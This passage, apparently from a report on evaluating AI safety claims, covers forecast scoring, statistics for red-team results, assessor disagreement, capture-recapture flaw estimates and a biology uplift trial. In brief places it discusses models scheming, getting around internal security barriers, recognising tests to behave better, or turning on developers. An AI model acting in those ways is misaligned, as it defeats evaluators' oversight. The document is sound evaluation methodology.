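For dangerous events, I think most companies would want the logarithmic score or something close to it. If a disaster happens, an evaluator who gave it a 1% chance gets a Brier score of 0.98, and one who gave it a 0.01% chance gets almost the same score, 0.9998. Their logarithmic scores are 4.6 and 9.2. But an evaluator who forecasts 0% for an event that then happens gets an infinite penalty, which no number of good forecasts can offset. *Language Generation with Strictly Proper Scoring Rules* (2024) mentions this lack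 of an upper limit as a long-standing criticism. A company can avoid the problem by not accepting forecasts of 0% or 100%, which no evaluator should make anyway.

### Scoring ranges and rates

Evaluators forecast many quantities by giving a range for each. Their 80% ranges should contain the outcome eight times in ten, but counting how many do is a poor way to score them. An evaluator can get a perfect result by giving eight ranges so wide that they are certain to contain the outcome and two that are too narrow to contain it.

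A better rule penalizes width as well as misses. For an 80% range, the usual penalty is the width of the range plus ten times the distance by which the outcome falls outside it. The ten is 2 divided by the 20% chance of a miss. In our example, the range of 10 to 60 gets a penalty of 50 if the true rate is 40, and 50 + 150 = 200 if it is 75. A narrower range of 30 to 50 would get a penalty of only 20 if the true rate is 40, but 270 if it is 75. This rule is proper in the sense that *Calibration Scoring Rules for Practical Prediction Training* (2018) gives for ranges, meaning that forecasters do best on average by giving the range they really believe.

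Because rates of misbehaviour are so small, a forecast's error is more informative as a ratio than as a difference. If the evaluator forecasts 25 false claims per 100,000 replies and the true figure is 100, she is wrong by only 0.075 percentage points, but users got false answers four times as often as she expected. Dividing the larger rate by the smaller one, as Williams and colleagues do, shows that she was wrong by a factor of 4. The factor would be the same if she had forecast 100 and the true figure was 25, so she should always add whether the forecast was too high or too low.

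Division by zero is undefined, so Williams and colleagues add half a case to each count and one to the sample size. A count of zero in 200,000 then becomes a rate of 0.25 per 100,000. A range can also be written as an estimate and a factor, so "between 10 and 60" becomes roughly "25, give or take a factor of 2.5".

Even a forecast with a clear range can go badly wrong, as one from METR shows. METR measures a model's "time horizon", the length of software task, in human working time, at which the model succeeds about half the time. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, who now works there, gave a middle estimate of 24 hours for the longest time horizon at the end of the year, with a 60% range of about 15 to 40. By early March a new model had reached about 12 hours. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) called her forecast much too conservative and guessed that the year-end figure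 would pass 100 hours.

In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, put the best public models at up to 27 hours. If that were the final figure, Cotra's earlier forecast would be off by a factor of 1.1 and her revised one by a factor of nearly 4. But METR got the 27 hours from a new, harder set of tasks, and both forecasts were about the old set. Cotra had warned in March that her colleagues might struggle to make tasks long enough to remain useful through the year. A forecaster who foresees this problem can say in advance how the forecast should be scored if the measurement changes.

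The measurement is uncertain, too. The 12-hour estimate from March had a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, calculated that a systematic error in METR's estimates of how long the tasks take people could move time horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. That is enough to push the estimate for a true 24-hour horizon outside Cotra's range at either end. With measurements this uncertain, a miss may be weak evidence about the forecaster's skill.

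### Beating a simple rival

An evaluator's forecast can be accurate even if she learned nothing from her tests. Suppose the last model made 24 false claims per 100,000 replies, the evaluator forecasts 30 for the new one, and the true figure is 25. Her forecast is off by a factor of only 1.2, but the old figure would have been off by a factor of 1.04, so her testing made the forecast worse.

Predicting "no change from the last model" takes no effort, so a forecast that can't beat that prediction is no evidence that the tests work. It can be surprisingly hard to beat. Williams and colleagues' forecasts, which came from a very large simulation, didn't beat it overall. For a quantity that is growing quickly, a fairer baseline is "the trend continues". In January, the long-run trend in time horizons pointed to a little under 20 hours by the end of the year. Cotra forecast 24 hours because recent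 progress looked faster, so any skill in that forecast was in the hours added to the trend.

A forecast of "no change" may do well for years and then miss the one sudden jump that matters. An evaluator who sees such a jump coming is valuable even if her average score is mediocre. To test for this ability, we have to count the times she predicted a jump and nothing happened, as well as the times the rate did jump, because "no change" is bound to do badly if we look only at the jumps.

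### How many forecasts it takes to detect overconfidence

Suppose an evaluator makes 20 independent claims and is 95% sure of each. If her confidence is right, she should expect one of them to fail, but more could easily fail by chance. The probability of three or more failures is about 7.5%, and the probability of four or more is about 1.6%. So two failures mean very little, three are a reason to look more closely, and four are fairly strong evidence that she is overconfident.

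Even four failures are weaker evidence of overconfidence if someone picked the evaluator out of a large group because of them. Among 60 evaluators with perfectly accurate confidence, we should expect about one to have four or more failures by chance.

An overconfident evaluator can also pass easily. Suppose her claims are right only 85% of the time, so they fail three times as often as she thinks. She has only about a 35% chance of four or more failures in 20 claims, and with fewer failures she will look acceptable. A test with 100 claims is much better. Ten or more failures would occur only about 3% of the time if her confidence were justified, but about 94% of the time if she were right on only 85% of claims.

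Excessive caution is even harder to detect. An evaluator who is right to be 95% confident in each claim will have no failures in 20 claims about 36% of the time, so a perfect record doesn't show that she should have been more confident. The chance of a perfect record doesn't fall below 5% until she has made 59 claims.

All of this depends on the claims being independent, and claims about one model rarely are. If all 20 assume that the model didn't detect that it was being tested, and it did, many may be wrong for the same reason. In the extreme case, 20 claims provide no more evidence than one. Collecting a few claims about each of many models is therefore better than collecting 20 from a single system card.

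### Events too rare to score

The claims that matter most are about catastrophes, and scoring them directly doesn't work. Suppose that Omar gives each new model a 0.1% chance of causing a catastrophe in its first year, while Petra gives it 1%. They watch 100 models and nothing happens. This result had a 90% chance if Omar is right and a 37% chance if Petra is right, so it favours Omar only slightly, even though their estimates differ by a factor of ten. Observing 100 models would also take years.

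Scoring rules can't solve this problem. For each model that causes no catastrophe, Omar's logarithmic score is better than Petra's by 0.009. If a model does cause one, his score is worse than hers by 2.3, which cancels his advantage from about 250 models that didn't. In practice, their ranking depends on whether a catastrophe has happened yet.

A forecast of a small probability is hard to check only when there are too few opportunities to observe the event. If a model misbehaves in one of every thousand conversations, a sample of 200,000 will contain about 200 cases, which is enough to check a forecast of that rate.

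Evaluators can divide the path to a catastrophe into steps and score their forecasts of the more common ones. Omar might reach his 0.1% for a biological attack by multiplying a 50% chance that outsiders will get past the model's safeguards, a 10% chance that the model would then give someone with basic training the practical ability they lacked, and a 2% chance that such a person would use it to cause a catastrophe. Every release provides some evidence about the first number. Trials with real novices, whose results experts have already tried to forecast, can provide some about the second. But nothing tests the third, and if it should be 20%, Omar's final estimate is too low by a factor of ten even if the other two numbers are right.

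Similarly, an evaluator who worries about sabotage can forecast how often a model will get around minor security barriers inside the company, which happens often enough to count. But a model may do this just to finish a task. The count could also fall while the danger stayed the same, if the company fixed the minor incidents but not whatever would cause a major one.

Some evidence suggests that stand-ins can be poor predictors. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for scheming (secretly pursuing aims their developers don't share), built tests of whether models could reason about themselves and about what others believe. These tests were meant to give early warning of the ability to scheme, but they had only limited power to predict the results when Apollo later tested for scheming itself. Apollo calls this a small piece of evidence and warns against drawing broad conclusions.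 However, both sets of tests came from the same organisation and used similar set-ups, and a real catastrophe would differ from a test much more than these tests differed from each other.

Evaluators can also extrapolate from a small test to a larger one. Anthropic has a method that estimates how likely each of a modest number of questions is to draw out a harmful answer, then uses the highest estimates to predict what will happen with many more questions. In cases where it mattered which of two models Anthropic used to generate attacks on a fixed budget, the forecasts picked the better one 79% of the time. The method extends a test to rarer answers as long as the new questions are like the old ones, so it can't predict dangers from a kind of use nobody sampled.

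### Predicting a test before running it

Evaluators can forecast the results of their own tests, so they don't have to wait for real-world outcomes. In *Evaluating Predictions of Model Behaviour* (April 2024), written for the AI policy research organisation GovAI, Alan Chan proposed making such forecasts a routine check on how well a company understands its models. His main example is a regulator that has to approve risky models before release.

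The company gives the regulator its model and its test results. The regulator builds a second set of tests on the same kind of task, with more varied inputs, and describes them to the company's staff in detail. The staff work under supervision so that they can't run the new tests. They predict whether the model will succeed at each one, and the regulator compares their predictions with what the model does. If the predictions are little better than chance, the regulator has reason to trust the company's safety claims less. It can ask for more testing or closer monitoring, or block the release until the predictions improve.

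Chance is too low a standard, however, because someone who always answers "yes" will do well if the model usually succeeds. Chan also suggests a better one, comparing the staff with a control group who know only basic facts such as the model's size and the computing power used to train it. Asking for probabilities instead of yes or no would also help, because the regulator could then use a proper scoring rule to check the staff's confidence as well as their answers.

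Chan worries that underestimating a dangerous ability may do more harm than overestimating it. But if the regulator punishes underestimates more heavily, companies will learn to overestimate. He suggests also grading their reasoning, or looking for companies that repeatedly overestimate. I would rather keep caution out of the forecast. The regulator can score both errors by the same proper scoring rule and then act on a small probability, for instance by requiring safeguards whenever the forecast probability of a dangerous ability is above 10%.

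He also has two doubts about the whole idea. A company could skip the predictions and just run more tests, and perhaps everyone predicts so badly that the scores wouldn't separate good evaluators from bad ones. Running more tests would teach the company more about the model, but it can learn about the people who interpret the tests only from their predictions. People also seem to be able to forecast at least some test results. In a survey by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, 413 people predicted how AI would develop in 2025. They were about right on benchmark scores overall, though they underestimated progress on Cybench, a set of hacking tasks, and overestimated how much the public would come to care about AI. The staff member who ruled on the outcomes and chose the scoring method kept his own name off the leaderboard, and a similar precaution would make sense for any company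 that grades itself.

Software may soon provide another baseline for judging an evaluator's forecasts. In *Anticipatory Evaluation of Language Models*, Park, Mendes and colleagues (2025) collected 2,290 test results to find out whether language models can predict a score from only a written description of the task and the set-up. An evaluator who has spent weeks with a model ought to predict its scores better than a program given only that description.

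The most serious objection comes from the evaluation gap, since an evaluator who predicts test results well may still fail to predict how a model behaves in the real world. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) notes that a model that answers 60% of a set of cybersecurity questions correctly should do about as well on other questions from the set. Real tasks, however, don't come from that set. Hubinger (2023) had already gone further in *Towards understanding-based safety evaluations*. He most wants to know whether a model will turn on its developers once it can get away with it, and nobody can stage that situation in advance. He sees no clear reason why people who predict ordinary tests well would also predict this well. They might not even understand the model, since they could make their predictions by training a similar one and watching what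 it does.

I think Hubinger is right about good scores, but a bad score should make an evaluator less confident. If she is 95% sure of each prediction about next week's tests and only 70% of them come true, she shouldn't be 95% sure about what criminals will do with the model next year.

A company can also measure how quickly its evaluators' forecasts get worse as conditions become less familiar. It could ask them to predict results on new questions from a familiar set, then on a new set that tests the same skill, then on the same tasks with different tools, and finally what ordinary users will see. If their typical error grows from a factor of 1.2 to 1.5, then 2, then 4, nobody should believe their claim to know the rate of some unfamiliar misbehaviour to within a factor of 1.5. If the error hardly grows, they deserve more trust than their critics may want to give them, though still not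 on the question Hubinger cares about most.

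## Working out how much a red-team result can show

Forecasts take time to score, but on the day a test ends, an evaluator can partly check her confidence by calculating how much the result can show. This calculation is easiest for red teaming. Suppose Leila, an evaluator, sends a model 520 harmful requests, the number in a public set that researchers often use. The model refuses them all, and she wants to know how confident the result should make her.

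### What 520 refusals rule out

Suppose the model would give a harmful answer to a share p of requests like Leila's, and that each request is a separate trial. The chance that it refuses one request is 1 − p, so the chance that it refuses all n of them is (1 − p)ⁿ. Leila can look for the value of p at which a clean result would have had only a 5% chance:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms of both sides gives n ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so

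p ≈ 3/n

This is the "rule of three". For 520 requests it gives 0.58%, and the exact calculation gives 0.57%, or about 1 in 174. If the model's true rate were higher than that, Leila would have had less than a 5% chance of seeing no harmful answers.

Drug researchers have used the rule for decades. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* traces it back to 1975 in the medical literature and says that regulators require it when a trial finds no cases of a suspected side effect. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for reviewers of medical studies, recommends asking of any such trial how thoroughly the researchers looked for side effects, and how many patients they studied and for how long. The rule of three accounts only for the number of patients.

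The 0.57% is an upper limit on the rate of harmful answers, not an estimate of it. A model that never gives a harmful answer would get the same limit, because when a test finds no harmful answers, the limit depends only on how many requests Leila sent. Similarly, a rare side effect that nobody had in a small drug trial can get an upper limit far above its real frequency. Leila's result still doesn't rule out a serious problem in a popular model, because at a rate of 0.57%, a million requests like hers would produce 5,700 harmful answers.

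The limit also doesn't mean there is a 95% chance that the true rate is below 0.57%. Suppose 999 of every 1,000 models give harmful answers to 1% of such requests, and one model never does. About five of the 999 bad models would pass Leila's test by luck, as would the good one, so a model that passed would probably still be bad. If nearly all models were good, a model that passed would almost certainly be good, but Leila could have guessed that without testing it.

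### How far a clean result should change her mind

In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) calculates how much a clean result should shift an evaluator's belief between two possible harm rates. Kaur works for a security company, APIsec, which might benefit from demand for more testing, but anyone can check the arithmetic with a calculator.

Call the higher rate p₁ and the lower one p₀. The likelihood ratio is the chance of a clean result at the higher rate divided by its chance at the lower rate:

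Likelihood ratio = [(1 − p₁)/(1 − p₀)]ⁿ

Leila multiplies her odds that the model has the higher rate by this ratio. A ratio of 1 leaves her odds unchanged, and a ratio close to 0 is strong evidence for the lower rate.

| Rates compared | Chance of 520 refusals at the higher rate | Chance at the lower rate | Likelihood ratio | Refusals needed to cut the odds tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% and 0.5% | 0.5% | 7.4% | 0.07 | 458 |
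| 0.1% and 0.05% | 59% | 77% | 0.77 | 4,602 |
| 0.01% and 0.005% | 95% | 97% | 0.97 | 46,049 |

If Leila starts out thinking that harm rates of 1% and 0.5% are equally likely, 520 refusals in 520 requests should lower her probability for 1% from 50% to about 7%. If the two rates are instead 0.1% and 0.05%, the same result should lower her probability for the higher rate only to 44%. The result is therefore good evidence for a company's claim to have halved a harm rate of 1%, but almost no evidence for a claim to have halved a rate of 0.1%.

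The ratio compares only the two rates Leila puts into it. In the first row, a clean result would be surprising at either rate, so she should also suspect that the true rate is lower than both.

A single harmful answer can be reassuring, too. At a rate of 1%, Leila should expect about five harmful answers to 520 requests. Getting only one is about 7 times as likely at a rate of 0.5%, so it favours the lower rate. If she is comparing 0.1% with 0.05%, one harmful answer favours the higher rate, but only weakly, because it is about 1.5 times as likely at 0.1%.

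How much evidence an evaluator needs depends on how bad each mistake would be and on her starting odds. Suppose that releasing a dangerous model would be 100 times as bad as needlessly delaying a safe one. She should then release the model only if the odds that it is dangerous are 1 to 100 or lower. If "dangerous" means a rate of 1% and "safe" means 0.5%, an evaluator who starts from even odds needs 915 refusals to reach that threshold. With rates of 0.01% and 0.005%, she needs 92,097. But if her odds were already 1 to 100 before the test, she could release the model without sending any requests. Two evaluators who disagree about whether a test was big enough may actually disagree about how likely the model seemed to be dangerous before the test.

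### When 520 requests are fewer than 520 trials

These sums assume that the requests are independent. In practice, test writers often produce many versions of the same request, and a model that refuses one version is likely to refuse the next. Statisticians make a rough correction by dividing the number of requests by

1 + (m − 1)ρ

where m is the number of versions in each family and ρ is the correlation between answers within a family. With 25 versions per family and a correlation of 0.1, Leila should divide by 3.4. Her 520 requests then carry about as much information as 153 independent ones, and her upper limit rises from 0.57% to about 2%.

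The correction matters even more for human red teams. An expert may try a hundred requests, choosing each one based on the last answer. Kaur counts this as one trial, because a hundred attempts by someone following one line of thought can all fail for the same reason. If five experts work separately and all fail, that counts as five trials. The rule of three is too rough for so few trials, but the exact formula gives an upper limit of 45% for the chance that another expert like them would succeed.

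Published results don't always make clear what the evaluators counted. In the model card for Claude 2, released in 2023, Anthropic reported that 4 of 328 prompts had produced a response more harmful than a standard refusal. That puts the rate per prompt between 0.33% and 3.09%. But Anthropic collected five responses to each prompt, and Kaur points out that nobody can work out the rate per response from the published figures, even though users receive individual responses.

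Leila's result is also weaker evidence about people who can make many attempts. If a model gives a harmful answer to one request in a thousand, someone who makes a thousand independent attempts has a 63% chance of getting at least one harmful answer.

For tasks with several steps, the risk from repeated attempts depends on what happens after a failure. Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026), in *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, consider an AI agent that must complete four steps in order. Testers start it at each step ten times, and it fails all forty times. At 97.5% confidence, these results can't rule out a success rate of about 9% at every step.

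If each failure sends the agent back to the beginning, it needs four successes in a row. The forty failures are enough to show that it has at most a 1% chance of finishing within 169 attempts, where an attempt is one try at one step. If the agent keeps its progress after a failure, the same forty failures show this for only 10 attempts. Both figures assume that the agent does no better in real use than it did from the testers' starting points, and the test can't confirm this assumption.

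### A red team that succeeds against everything

A harm rate depends on the red team as well as the model, so interpreting a team's failure requires knowing how often it succeeds against other models. Suppose a team succeeds with probability q₁ against dangerous models and q₀ against safe ones. The likelihood ratio for a dangerous model over a safe one is then (1 − q₁)/(1 − q₀) if the team fails and q₁/q₀ if it succeeds.

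| Chance of success against a dangerous model | Against a safe model | Likelihood ratio if the team fails | If it succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10% | 0.11 | 9 |
| 90% | 85% | 0.67 | 1.06 |
| 90% | 90% | 1 | 1 |

All three teams do equally well against dangerous models. A single failure by the first team divides the odds that a model is dangerous by nine. Leila would need about 4,400 refusals to get equally strong evidence that a model's harm rate is 0.05% rather than 0.1%. The third team's failures are not evidence, and neither are its successes, although they may look alarming in a report, because the team is just as likely to succeed against a safe model as against a dangerous one.

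A red team can easily report success against a safe model if it counts harmless answers, such as facts from a school textbook, or uses a kind of access that no criminal would have.

To measure q₁, a company has to try its red team on models it already knows to be dangerous, for example because it planted a fault in them. Kaur says AI companies routinely build models with a known dangerous ability but hardly ever publish how often their red teams succeed against them. The other number, q₀, is harder to measure because nobody can be certain that a model is safe. Even a good measurement of q₁ may be too high for a new model if that model recognises the test and behaves better during it.

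### Estimating the flaws that nobody found

When a red team finds flaws, evaluators need to know how many are left. Two teams can estimate this if they search separately and then compare their lists. Biologists estimate animal populations the same way. They catch and mark some animals, release them, and later see how many marked animals turn up in a second catch.

Suppose the first team finds 20 flaws, the second finds 15, and 10 flaws are on both lists. The second team found 10 of the first team's 20, so it seems to catch about half of the flaws there are. If its 15 flaws are half of the total, there are 30:

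Total ≈ (20 × 15)/10 = 30

Together the teams found 25 different flaws (20 + 15 − 10), so about 5 remain. This estimate is rough because the numbers are small, and a standard approximation puts the number remaining between 0 and about 11. If only 5 flaws had been on both lists, the formula would have given a total of 60, with 30 still to find.

The formula assumes that the second team is as likely to find a flaw the first team missed as one it found. This is usually too optimistic, because some flaws are hard for any team to find. Suppose a model has 20 easy flaws, which each team has a 90% chance of finding, and 20 hard ones, which each team has a 10% chance of finding. Each team will find about 20 flaws, with about 16 in common. The formula then gives a total of 25. Since the teams have found 24 between them, they will think only one is left, when there are 16.

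In the extreme case, neither team can find certain flaws. If the first example had included 30 more flaws of this kind, one team would still have found 20 flaws and the other 15, with 10 in common. They would still have estimated that 5 flaws remained, when the true number was 35.

Software engineers have tested the method on documents whose faults they knew. In *Quantitative Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models to Control Software Inspections*, Briand, El Emam and colleagues (1997) used data from NASA professionals who had searched software requirements for faults. The estimates tended to be too low, and no version of the formula was accurate enough with fewer than four inspectors. With four or five, the best versions allowed for some faults being harder to find than others, and typically erred by between 5% and 16%. In *An Experimental Evaluation of Capture-Recapture in Software Inspections*,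 Wohlin, Runeson and Brantestam also found that the usual method underestimates the remaining faults, and they proposed correcting the estimate with a factor based on experience.

An earlier group had no documents with known faults, so it asked the inspectors whether the estimates seemed plausible. Briand and colleagues report that the inspectors said yes, but this shows only that the formula's estimates matched the inspectors' own confidence.

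If the two teams share ideas, their lists will be too similar and the formula will underestimate how many flaws remain. It will greatly overestimate the number if one team looks only for chemistry flaws and the other only for hacking flaws, because they will find few in common. The estimate will also be too high if the teams describe the same flaw in different words and nobody notices that the reports match.

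The estimate doesn't reveal these errors. Theodoro (2026), in *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded*, used overlapping records to count what an AI agent had done when some of its actions were missing from every log. In a working system that lost records, the 95% ranges contained the true number in 269 of 277 usable runs. Theodoro also ran simulations in which the logs lost a fifth more of the actions that one of the three records could never show. The ranges then contained the true number only 19% of the time, but they were hardly wider. An evaluator who sees a narrow range therefore still has to find out how the teams worked.

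### Who decides that an attack succeeded

Red teams often summarise their results as an attack success rate, the share of attempts that an assessor judges to have produced harm. The assessor is often software, and the definition of harm it applies may differ from the evaluator's. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 76 red-teaming papers and found that 23 did not define harm and only five developed their own definition. Most of the others took a definition from earlier work or left an existing assessor to determine what counted as harm.

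Wan and colleagues ran eight automated assessors on the same 1,040 answers. The answers came from two older Meta models, Llama 2 and Llama 3, each given the same 520 requests under one kind of attack. The measured attack success rate ranged from 1.9% to 7.7%, depending on the assessor and the model. A human who read all the answers found rates of 4.2% for Llama 2 and 5.0% for Llama 3, a difference too small to show that either model was weaker.

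Six of the assessors also put the two models within one percentage point of each other. But one assessor gave 4.4% for Llama 2 and 1.9% for Llama 3, while another gave 3.5% and 7.7%. A researcher would have called Llama 2 the weaker model using the first assessor and Llama 3 the weaker model using the second. Only the second difference remained statistically significant after correcting for the number of comparisons, so chance may explain part of the first.

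Judged against the human's labels, the two assessors made different mistakes. The first missed 16 of the 26 harmful answers from Llama 3, mostly fake news and fake reviews. The second flagged 34 answers from Llama 3 that the human considered harmless, and 32 of those appear to have been refusals. It apparently reacted to words like "bomb" even when the model was declining to help with one.

Overall agreement between assessors can hide this problem. All eight gave the same verdict on 928 of the 1,040 answers, but everyone counted nearly all of those as harmless. The assessors disagreed on the other 112, which included 39 of the 48 answers that the human counted as harmful.

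The cut-off for success also changes the result. One assessor scored harm from 1 to 5. The success rate was 4.6% when a score of 3 or more counted as success, and 1.3% when only a 5 did.

If software classified Leila's 520 responses as refusals, these errors change what she can conclude from them. The assessor that missed so many of Llama 3's harmful answers caught 27 of the 48 harmful answers overall, or 56%. If it caught the same share in her test, her upper limit would rise from 0.57% to about 1%. The assessor that flagged refusals also made the opposite error, flagging about 4.5% of the answers that the human considered harmless. At that rate, even a perfectly safe model could seem to fail about 23 of her 520 requests.

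One person supplied all the human labels, and other people might have judged some cases differently. The study also covered only two old models and one set of English requests. Success rates can still be useful, because some differences were too large for the choice of assessor to matter. For example, all eight assessors agreed that a second kind of attack succeeded far more often than the first.

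### When two success rates are comparable

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2025) argue in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that success rates can be compared only if they describe quantities worth comparing and each rate is a valid measurement of its quantity.

Their main example of the first condition failing is a published comparison of two attacks on the same model, with success rates of 89% and 31%. The researchers counted the first attack as successful if any of 392 answers to a request was harmful, but the second attack got only one answer per request. An attack that works 1% of the time has a 98% chance of working at least once in 392 tries. The first attack may still have been better, but the two percentages don't show that. The same problem can arise when a company compares a new model with an old one after giving its red team more time with the new one.

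A rate can fail the second condition when answering the test requests wouldn't clearly break the rules. Chouldechova and colleagues looked at ten requests that another group had written to get models to break OpenAI's rules on political activities. They judged that answering would clearly break the rules for one request, be borderline for seven, and be clearly acceptable for two. The other group had reported success rates above 80% in this category, which made the models look much less safe than the evidence warranted.

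An assessor's errors can also make two equally safe models appear to differ in safety. Suppose both models give harmful answers to half of the requests, and the assessor judges 80% of each model's answers correctly. With the first model, it catches 90% of the harmful answers and wrongly flags 30% of the harmless ones, so the reported rate is (90% + 30%)/2 = 60%. With the second model, it catches 76% and wrongly flags 16%, so the reported rate is 46%. A company would have to check the assessor's errors separately for each model to discover that they caused the entire 14-point gap. Chouldechova and colleagues found that researchers rarely make this check.

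### What the red team was told to look for

Instructions also affect the results. Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, looked at 228 earlier red-teaming exercises and methods and found instructions ranging from a single line to several hundred words. Some named one narrow risk, while others just asked people to make the AI behave badly.

The researchers then rewrote five real sets of instructions to cover three kinds of harm at three levels of detail, which gave 45 versions. An AI model acting as the red team followed each version to attack five models, including itself, making 22,500 attempts in total. Attempts succeeded 21.7% of the time when the instructions included examples of harmful behaviour, compared with 14.4% when they didn't. Instructions that defined harm did slightly worse than those that didn't, with success rates of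 15.1% and 18.7%. Short and long instructions both did better than medium-length ones.

The kind of harm named in the instructions affected the odds of success nearly as much as which model was attacked. A typical change in the kind of harm raised or lowered the odds by a factor of 1.24, compared with 1.31 for a typical change of model. A low success rate may therefore mean that the model is robust, or that the instructions named a kind of harm the model handles well.

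The evidence about examples and definitions is weaker than the number of attempts suggests, because their presence varied only between the five original sets of instructions, and other differences between those sets could explain the results. Human red-teamers might also respond to the instructions differently from an AI model. Whatever the exact percentages, if nobody asked the team to look for psychological harm, its failure to report any is very weak evidence that there is none.

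Giving two red teams the same instructions can also distort an estimate based on the overlap between their findings. The teams will tend to search the same places, so they may find many of the same flaws and wrongly conclude that few remain.

### Finding problems without measuring rates

Many red-teamers would reply that they are looking for problems the company can fix, and never meant to measure a rate. Chouldechova and colleagues accept this, and say their argument doesn't apply to red teaming that serves as an "existence proof", which shows that a certain kind of failure can happen.

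The reply works for claims such as "this model can give usable instructions for making this poison" or "this safeguard has a hole in it". One confirmed example establishes such a claim, regardless of the team's instructions or how many attempts it made. The evaluator still needs to check that the answer is harmful and that the team can reproduce it. Nobody has to estimate a harm rate before repairing the hole.

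The reply doesn't protect claims about how common a problem is. A team that breaks a model once in ten thousand attempts has shown that the model can fail, but a headline calling it "easily broken" would need a failure rate to support it. The reply also doesn't support a company's claim that its new model is safer than the old one, which needs comparable trials, or that few flaws are left, which needs an estimate of what the team missed. And a team that set out only to find problems can't later treat finding none as proof of safety. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that red teams often miss bugs, especially when they have limited access or resources.

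Claims that a company has fixed a problem fall in between. If the original attack no longer works, the company has shown that it blocked that attack. To show that it fixed the underlying weakness, it needs new attempts by people who are free to vary the attack. The same arithmetic applies to their failed attempts.

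## Checking capability tests against real-world trials

Safety evaluators usually want to know what people could do with a model, which capability tests measure only indirectly. Anthropic, for example, relied largely on test scores to judge how much Mythos 5.1 might help someone make a known weapon. The most direct way to check such a conclusion is a randomised trial, in which researchers give AI to a randomly chosen group and compare how well people with and without it do real work. If experts write down their forecasts first, researchers can also see how well those experts interpret test scores.

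Two trials from 2025, one with novices in a biology laboratory and one with software developers, came with forecasts of this kind. In both, most forecasters expected AI to help much more than it did. Not long before, though, another group of experts had underestimated how well AI would do on the capability tests themselves.

### Experts who expected too little

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* (2025) collects predictions from 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalists with strong records in forecasting tournaments. Among other things, they predicted when an AI model would match the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of questions about how to fix experiments that have gone wrong. Most thought this would not happen until after 2030, but OpenAI's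 o3 model had done it by April 2025, within months of the survey.

Most of the experts had doctorates, and 59% knew both biosecurity and laboratory biology. But they all forecast the same event, so their mistake counts as one miss rather than 68.

The median expert put the risk of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028 at 0.3%, or 1.5% if a model matched the virologists' score on the test. This fivefold increase makes sense only if skill on the test carries over to some extent to laboratory work.

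### Novices in a laboratory

Active Site, a nonprofit that evaluates AI in biology, looked for that effect in the summer of 2025. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial with 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with little or no laboratory experience. An independent statistician randomly assigned 77 of them to a group that could use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the classifiers that normally block dangerous exchanges. The other 76 had only the internet.

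The participants worked alone for eight weeks, in 39 four-hour sessions, on tasks that resemble parts of reconstructing a virus. They had a fully equipped laboratory and unlimited attempts. Their only instruction was safety training and, before they were randomly assigned to groups, four hours of training in how to use AI. The staff who judged their results didn't know which group a sample came from.

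The main outcome was how many people finished all three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). Two more successes in the AI group would have put it ahead. The success rate with AI was 0.79 times the rate without it (95% confidence interval 0.24 to 2.62), so on this evidence alone, AI might have cut the success rate to about a quarter or more than doubled it.

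The trial was too small to answer the question reliably because so few people finished. Hong and colleagues calculated that it had only about a 36% chance of detecting an effect that doubled the odds of success.

Other results point to a modest benefit. In the AI group, 69% completed the cell-growing task, compared with 55% of the others, a difference just short of statistical significance. Among people who attended at least 35 sessions, the figures were 80% and 63%. That difference was significant, but excluding dropouts means the comparison is no longer fully randomized. The AI group also succeeded at this task about six days sooner. When the researchers divided four of the tasks into 22 smaller steps, the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them.

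Hong and colleagues combined the evidence from all five tasks in the trial and estimated that AI multiplies a novice's chance of success on a typical task by 1.4, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing the results, so it deserves less weight than the comparison they had planned. Still, the estimate fits the pattern in the smaller steps, and the trial is better described as showing some help, probably not a lot, than as showing none.

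### What the forecasters got wrong

Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 people to predict the trial's results before they were known (*How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*). Thirty were "superforecasters" (people with a record of accurate forecasts), 30 were biosecurity experts and 17 were virologists. The table gives their median forecasts and the rates the trial's team assumed when calculating how many participants it needed.

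| Source of the figures | Finish with internet only | Finish with AI | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trial team's planning assumption | 18.8% | 40.4% | 2.1 |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% | 1.3 |
| All 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% | 2.3 |
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% | 2.0 |
| **Actual result** | **6.6%** | **5.2%** | **0.8** |

All of these figures for the AI group were too high, and chance can't plausibly explain the gap. If the true success rate had been 27%, four or fewer of the 77 people would succeed in about one in a million trials. Even at the superforecasters' 16%, that would happen in about one in 280.

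It is less clear how wrong the forecasters were about AI's effect. The virologists missed both success rates by the most, but mainly because they overestimated novices in general, expecting 30% to finish without AI. They may have forgotten how hard the work was to learn. Their forecasts imply that AI would multiply the success rate by 1.3, close to the 1.4 that Hong and colleagues estimated for a typical task. The superforecasters' forecasts imply that AI would double the success rate, and the trial can't rule that out because its interval for the ratio goes up to 2.62.

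The trial is evidence against the 15-point gap between the two median forecasts for the whole sample, since a standard approximation puts the true gap between 9 points against AI and 6 points in its favour. Deciding how much to fear novices with AI also requires knowing the success rate itself, and the median forecast for that was too high by a factor of five.

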